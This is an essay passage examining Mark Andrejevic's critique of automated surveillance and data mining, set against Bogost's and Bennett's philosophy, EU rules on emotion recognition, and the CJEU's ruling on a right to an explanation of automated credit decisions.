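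Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban does not cover shops or private phones, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude sentiment analysis of written text. The ban also applies only when a system infers an emotion or intention, so a model that predicts Ruth's noodle orders from her calls and games might fall outside it even if her employer ran the model in the staff canteen. Data protection law could still apply. Andrejevic's idea of the placeholder helps explain this gap, which resembles the one he saw in privacy rules that protect only identifiable people.

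### From the drone to its surroundings

Delivery drones make Andrejevic's comparison between drones and marketing literal. The geographer Anna Jackman, in the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Sensing*, describes Amazon patents for drones that would collect data on their way to a customer, which Amazon would use to target advertisements to that person. A drone bringing cat food might record a damaged roof, and the customer might later see an advert for a roofer. Companies patent many things they never build, so the patents are evidence of Amazon's ideas more than of its practice. A few seconds of flight above a garden would probably reveal less about the customer than the phone used to order the cat food. But the drone could also collect data about neighbours who had ordered nothing.

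Andrejevic relied less on the drone in his later work. His essay "Automating Surveillance" (2019), which Real Life's *Outside the tower* discussed the same year, contrasts the panopticon with sensors built into everyday surroundings. The essay restates much of drone logic using three new terms.

"Operationalism" means that a system acts directly where older surveillance would have warned people. A speed-camera sign works only if drivers notice it and slow down, but a self-driving car that cannot exceed the limit needs no sign. Andrejevic expects such cars to largely end speeding, and accepts that this will bring benefits as well as concentrate control.

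"Environmentality", a term from Foucault, means governing people by changing their surroundings. The offer on Ruth's phone does this on a small scale, and a street whose billboards changed depending on who walked by would do it on a larger scale. Andrejevic's example is a district of Toronto that a sister company of Google planned to fill with sensors. A critic compared the plan to installing Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in streets and parks. The company abandoned the project in 2020.

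"Framelessness" means collecting data with no prior limit on what is relevant, where it is gathered or how much is kept. A factory's time clock recorded working hours, not what workers did at home. If any fact might predict something, there is no obvious reason to exclude the home. In 2025 Amazon bought Bee, which makes a wristband that listens to its wearer's conversations through the day and turns them into summaries and reminders. The wearer has chosen this, but the people they talk to may not have. Amazon also withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers keep their voice recordings off its servers. These speakers listen continuously for a wake word but normally send audio only after they detect it, so they still do not record everything.

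*Automated Media* (2020), the book that followed, extends the argument from surveillance to culture and politics. Andrejevic describes drone logic as a cascade in which each automated step creates a need for the next. Newer terms such as "environment" suit a smart speaker better than "drone" did, because people buy and install the speaker themselves. But he had chosen the drone partly because it prompts people to ask who sent it, and "environment" makes that question easier to forget.

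### If the inferences are weak

The evidence undercuts companies that claim to read emotions, but Andrejevic never said that they could. In his 2015 article he denied that words such as "mood" and "malintent" had to refer to any stable inner state. By 2019 he thought the danger was that people would act as if total surveillance could be perfected. Unreliable inference strengthens this part of his argument, because an employer who rejects an applicant after software misreads a frown still harms the applicant.

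It is a bigger problem for his account of influence. Ruth's advertiser can do without knowing her mood only if her phone data predict her orders better than something simpler would. In the mood studies, much of the accuracy came from knowing each person's average mood, and sensing usually added little. An advertiser who knew only that Ruth often orders noodles on Fridays might predict her orders nearly as well as one who tracked her calls and games. Andrejevic gives no sales figures to settle this. If sensing adds as little to predictions about shopping, constant monitoring gives companies less power over people's passing states than he suggests, though they still hold the data.

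Real Life finds the same spiral in the 2019 essay as in drone warfare, in which failures are used to justify collecting more data. The mood researchers partly fit this description. Hammelrath and colleagues suggest trying richer or more raw data, and Asselbergs and colleagues, whose models had performed worse than a simple average, recommended more finely timed measurements. But Asselbergs and colleagues also advised against using their method in clinics, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that phone sensing should supplement asking people how they feel, not replace it.

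## Experience reduced to sensor data

In *The Droning of Experience*, Andrejevic examines a conception of experience that doesn't require a person who can describe it, so a sensor could have experiences just as a shopper could. He finds this conception in both recent philosophy and the data business. Asking people how they feel, by contrast, assumes that an experience belongs to someone who can describe it.

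Andrejevic starts from Ian Bogost, a philosopher and game designer who argued in *Alien Phenomenology, or What It's Like to Be a Thing* (2012) that all things perceive one another, not only people and animals. As Andrejevic reads him, things experience one another only through the traces, or "exhaust", that each leaves on its surroundings. A hall carpet, for instance, reacts to people's feet by wearing thin where they walk, and somebody may then trip on the worn patch.

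Andrejevic argues that if being affected by something is enough to experience it, anything that can be affected is a sensor in the broadest sense, and the carpet is a crude counter of footsteps. A data-mining system registers many more traces, such as clicks, calls and movements, and reacts to them. Experience then becomes whatever such a system records, which excludes intention, motive and desire. One guest may cross the hall to look for a taxi and another to escape a conversation, but both wear down the carpet in the same way. Andrejevic calls the result "drone experience" and thinks it suits companies that want to influence people without interpreting them.

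### What Bogost and Bennett argue

Bogost belongs to the school of object-oriented ontology. Ellis (2015), in *Object-Oriented Ontology's Endless Ethics*, explains it as a response to Immanuel Kant, who concluded that people cannot know things as they are apart from human perception. Graham Harman, the school's main founder, accepts this limit but extends it to how all things encounter one another. A billiard ball encounters the table's cushion only in the ways a ball can, and the rest of the cushion stays hidden from it. The school says that things "withdraw" from one another.

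In *Understanding the "Experience" of Objects*, Bogost traces his interest to learning to program the 1977 Atari games console. One of its chips built up the television picture line by line, and he began to wonder what it was like to be such a machine. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had asked the same question about bats and argued that no description of their sonar could answer it. Bogost thinks this is also true of chips, so people can only speculate about them and use metaphors. He adds that all things exist equally, but that this does not make them equal in value.

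Andrejevic's first step is doubtful because he quotes only half of the sentence on which it rests. The whole sentence appears in FoAM's *Alien Phenomenology*, a set of reading notes that reproduces long passages of Bogost's book. Bogost wrote that we can characterise the experiences of things only by tracing their exhaust and speculating about how it relates to "the experiences internal to an object". The exhaust is therefore evidence of an experience, not the experience itself, as a groan is evidence of pain. Bogost believes that everything has this hidden interior, but a data miner has no use for it.

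Andrejevic could reply that an interior nobody can examine makes little practical difference. Ellis raises a similar difficulty with Bogost, who hopes that his speculations will give some insight into what a thing experiences but offers no way to judge their accuracy, and so risks relying only on the measurable traces. Bogost also compares his method to sending out a space probe that records, processes and reports information, which makes it similar to Andrejevic's drone.

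One of Bogost's examples is Tableau Machine, a system that used cameras to measure movement around a house and turned the data into abstract pictures on a screen there. It had the sensing, analysis and automated response of drone logic, but its designers did not use it to predict or change what the residents did. Andrejevic's political objections to drones are mostly about prediction and control, and someone could accept Bogost's philosophy without wanting either.

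The political theorist Jane Bennett has a more practical aim in *Vibrant Matter* (2010). She wants people to deal more intelligently and sustainably with the material world, and thinks they would if they took the "vitality" of things seriously. She means that food, storms and metals can obstruct human plans and have tendencies of their own. On this view, agency, the power to make something happen, is spread across people and things. To show this, Bennett sets aside what is distinctive about humans, but only "for a while and up to a point".

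One worry is that this turns people into mere things for others to use. In a passage that Trettien quotes in *Bennett 2010*, Bennett answers that she is raising the status of the matter from which people and everything else are made. Her answer shows that she does not intend to demean people, but thinking more highly of matter will not by itself stop an employer from treating staff badly.

### The end of theory

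Andrejevic compares both philosophers with Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) argued that companies such as Google no longer had to "settle for models at all". With enough data, they could measure what people did without asking why. In the same week, CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a response from Princeton, called the essay "a new low point" for the magazine's accuracy.

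Andrejevic (2014), in *The Big Data Divide*, also accepts only part of Anderson's argument. He says that analysts still need statistical models and knowledge of their field, and that data cannot determine which questions are worth asking. But he accepts the narrower claim that data mining can find useful patterns without explaining them. For example, Republican consultants noticed in the early 1970s that owners of Mercury cars were unusually likely to vote Republican. Campaigns later acquired the money and technology to exploit such patterns, and could do so without knowing why the patterns existed.

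The resemblance to Bogost is clearest in his fondness for lists. Bogost built a program that lists the titles of random Wikipedia articles, and he praises such lists for abandoning human-centred stories "in favor of worldly detail". Bennett's accounts of events also keep growing, because something else may always have contributed. Andrejevic sees in both writers the ambition to build a database that records everything without explaining any of it.

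The comparison fits Bennett less well. If a bridge collapsed in a storm, Bennett would add causes to the story by asking investigators to consider the wind and metal fatigue along with the engineer's decisions. A program of the kind Anderson admired might report only that bridges tend to fail in weeks when umbrella sales rise, without explaining why. Andrejevic partly concedes the difference when he says Bennett keeps the form of a narrative while making it impossible to finish.

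A resemblance would not refute either philosopher, since a theory can suit someone's purposes and still be true. Andrejevic says he came to the subject because he wondered why Bogost's account appealed to people, and the spread of sensors might well help explain that. In the UCSB abstract he goes further, accusing recent theory of aligning itself, "wittingly or not", with automated forms of knowledge. He doesn't offer evidence such as an executive who used object-oriented ontology to defend data collection, or a theorist who dropped an objection to it. Neither Bogost nor Bennett appears to have answered him in print. A reply could naturally begin with Bogost's distinction between existence and value, since a company can't justify ignoring people's reasons merely by showing that objects exist too.

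### Knowledge without comprehension

Andrejevic uses the word "post-comprehension" to describe several features of data mining. The patterns mean nothing to the people who produce them. Ruth, the noodle customer, doesn't regard a week of games and few phone calls as a message to anybody. The system searches for moments when people are receptive to influence, whatever they may be thinking. Its results are hard to predict, and it may be impossible to work out afterwards how it reached them. Andrejevic prefers "post" to "pre" because the analysts have stopped looking for an explanation, rather than putting it off until they have more data.

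These features do not always occur together. Ruth's model had two clues and three numbers, so anyone who saw it could work out why she received the offer. Ruth could not, because the company kept the model from her. This kind of secrecy is easier to fix than a pattern that even the company's engineers cannot follow.

Andrejevic takes little comfort in Google's assurance that no human reads its users' email, because automated systems can use a message without anyone reading it.

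Andrejevic finds support in the historian Ruth Leys, who in 2011 criticised the turn towards "affect" in the humanities. Affect theorists study bodily responses that they think operate before conscious thought and independently of it. In the passages he quotes, Leys argues that this separates feeling from meaning and intention, and so restores the division between mind and body that the theorists claimed to reject. Andrejevic sees the same division in neuromarketing, where researchers treat the body's reaction as what matters and people's reasons as a story they add later. Data miners claim to have no view on this, but he thinks they have already adopted one by ignoring people's reasons.

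Bennett could dispute part of this. In the preface to *Vibrant Matter* she equates affect with matter and denies that it is a separate force that enters the body. Leys's argument also causes Andrejevic some difficulty, because it may be a reason to think marketers mistaken rather than powerful. If feeling and meaning are inseparable, a company that tries to work on feelings alone will often fail, since an offer of noodles tempts only someone who knows what noodles are.

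### The big data divide and consent

People who cannot see the patterns in the data may still be affected by decisions based on them. In *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), boyd and Crawford distinguished the "Big Data rich", such as companies and universities that can obtain and process large datasets, from researchers who can't. Andrejevic extends this "big data divide" to the public, separating the "sorters", who can act on correlations, from the "sortees", whose lives those actions affect.

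Giving people copies of their own data would not close the divide. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had called for this access so that people's computers could help them run their lives. Andrejevic replies that one person's data are much less useful without everybody else's. A shopper with ten years of receipts cannot learn from them that people with similar receipts tend to miss loan payments. Even with everyone's receipts, the shopper would need the computing power to analyse them.

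Andrejevic concludes that data mining makes informed consent largely meaningless. Consent is informed when people know what they are agreeing to, but companies mine data to find patterns that nobody expected. Job applicants could hardly have agreed to be judged by their choice of browser before anyone had noticed the pattern.

This goes a little too far, because people do consent to things they cannot foresee. Volunteers in a drug trial accept that the drug may have unknown side effects, but they know the trial's purpose and can leave. Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi compare big data with biomedical research and identify the lack of an explanation, the reuse of data for new purposes, and the lack of meaningful alternatives as three obstacles to consent. A rule that confined data to a stated purpose would restore some of consent's value, even if the patterns found were still surprising.

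The lack of alternatives seems to have troubled the Australians whom Andrejevic studied. In a telephone survey of 1,106 adults in late 2011, 59 percent said websites collected too much information, and 73 percent said they needed to know more about what companies did with it. Several people in a follow-up discussion group wrote down "powerless". A 29-year-old woman said she clicked "agree" because "what else can I do?" The groups had only 22 participants, aged 20 to 31. Andrejevic suggests that their worries were vague because data mining is unpredictable, though he admits this is speculative. They may simply have needed the services and had no say in the terms.

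### A right to an explanation

European law has since given some people sorted by automated systems a way to ask questions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The firm refused to say more, claiming that the rest was a trade secret.

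In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to such decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The person must be able to understand the explanation and use it to contest the decision, so a complicated formula is not enough. The company must meet this duty even if its system is complex. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

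The CJEU suggested that a company might tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and gives Tom 54. The lender could tell him that he would have received 63 if he had lived in the next district. Tom would then know that his address made the difference, and he could complain that the lender has an old address or that the rule is unfair.

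This is a substantial answer to Andrejevic's worry about secrecy. It also discourages companies from using systems they can't explain, at least for decisions of this kind. But Tom has learned only how the lender used his address. Nobody has to tell him, or even know, why people in his district miss more payments. The lender can satisfy the Court by clearly describing a correlation it doesn't understand, so post-comprehension persists in a milder form.

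The explanation also comes too late to inform Tom's consent, since he supplied the data before anyone used them to refuse him. The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, which probably includes the decision on Tom's loan but not an advertisement for noodles. Companies might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each score, although the Court held in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision when another company relies heavily on it.

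### Alienation and the subject

Tom's score is also a fair example of what Andrejevic means by alienation. Tom chose a flat, paid some bills and forgot others, and these actions were turned into a number that he does not recognise and that serves the lender's purposes. Karl Marx similarly described factory workers as facing the goods they had made as someone else's property. Andrejevic thinks that systems of sensing and automated response extend this alienation to perception and everyday choices, because they also select what people see.

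Many theorists distrust the concept of alienation because it seems to assume a true human self from which people have been separated. Bogost's philosophy leaves even less room for it, because if everything is alien to everything else, Tom's distance from his score is ordinary. Andrejevic answers with a remark by Guy Debord, the French radical who wrote about the society of the spectacle, that alienation is the starting point for everything "providing that one departs from it". The remark means that people should first notice that they are estranged and then do something about it.

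Andrejevic also tries to keep the concept of alienation without the old idea of the self. He takes from the philosopher Daniel Smith an ethics that criticises whatever "separates a mode of existence from its power of acting". This covers Tom, who can't get a loan, but it also covers a thermostat with a cut wire, which nobody would call alienated. Tom differs because he had reasons for what he did and can fail to recognise them in the response he gets.

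Andrejevic's later work gives a fuller account of this person. His 2016 chapter on drone theory defends the connection between desire, language and subjectivity. *Surveillance, Desire, and the Obliteration of the Subject* (Andrejevic, 2016) draws on the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Jacques Lacan to explain what surveillance threatens. For Lacan, desire depends on a lack, and on other people, whose view of us we can never fully share. Marketers promise to discover what people want before they know it themselves. Taken to its limit, this promise would mean satisfying every desire before anyone felt it. Andrejevic compares the result to a womb and says it would obliterate the subject, since desire could not begin without a lack.

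The weak results of the mood studies suggest that no company is close to doing this. Even if he criticises it only as a fantasy, Andrejevic needs Lacan, or some other account of why it would be bad to have one's wishes met so promptly. A plainer account is that people partly find out what they want by putting it into words, and a system that acts first gives them less chance to do so. If the noodles arrived before Ruth had thought about supper, she would lose the chance to decide that she wanted soup, or to talk it over with her sister and change her mind.

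Andrejevic's idea of alienation therefore does need a human subject, but it assumes less about that subject than its critics think. Tom doesn't need a fixed nature or much self-understanding, and Lacan's subject has neither. Tom only has to act for reasons and be able to ask whether a decision takes them into account. Bennett could accept this much, because she sets aside the question of the human only up to a point. Bogost would find it harder to accept, unless he granted that being refused a loan is worse for Tom than being walked on is for a carpet.
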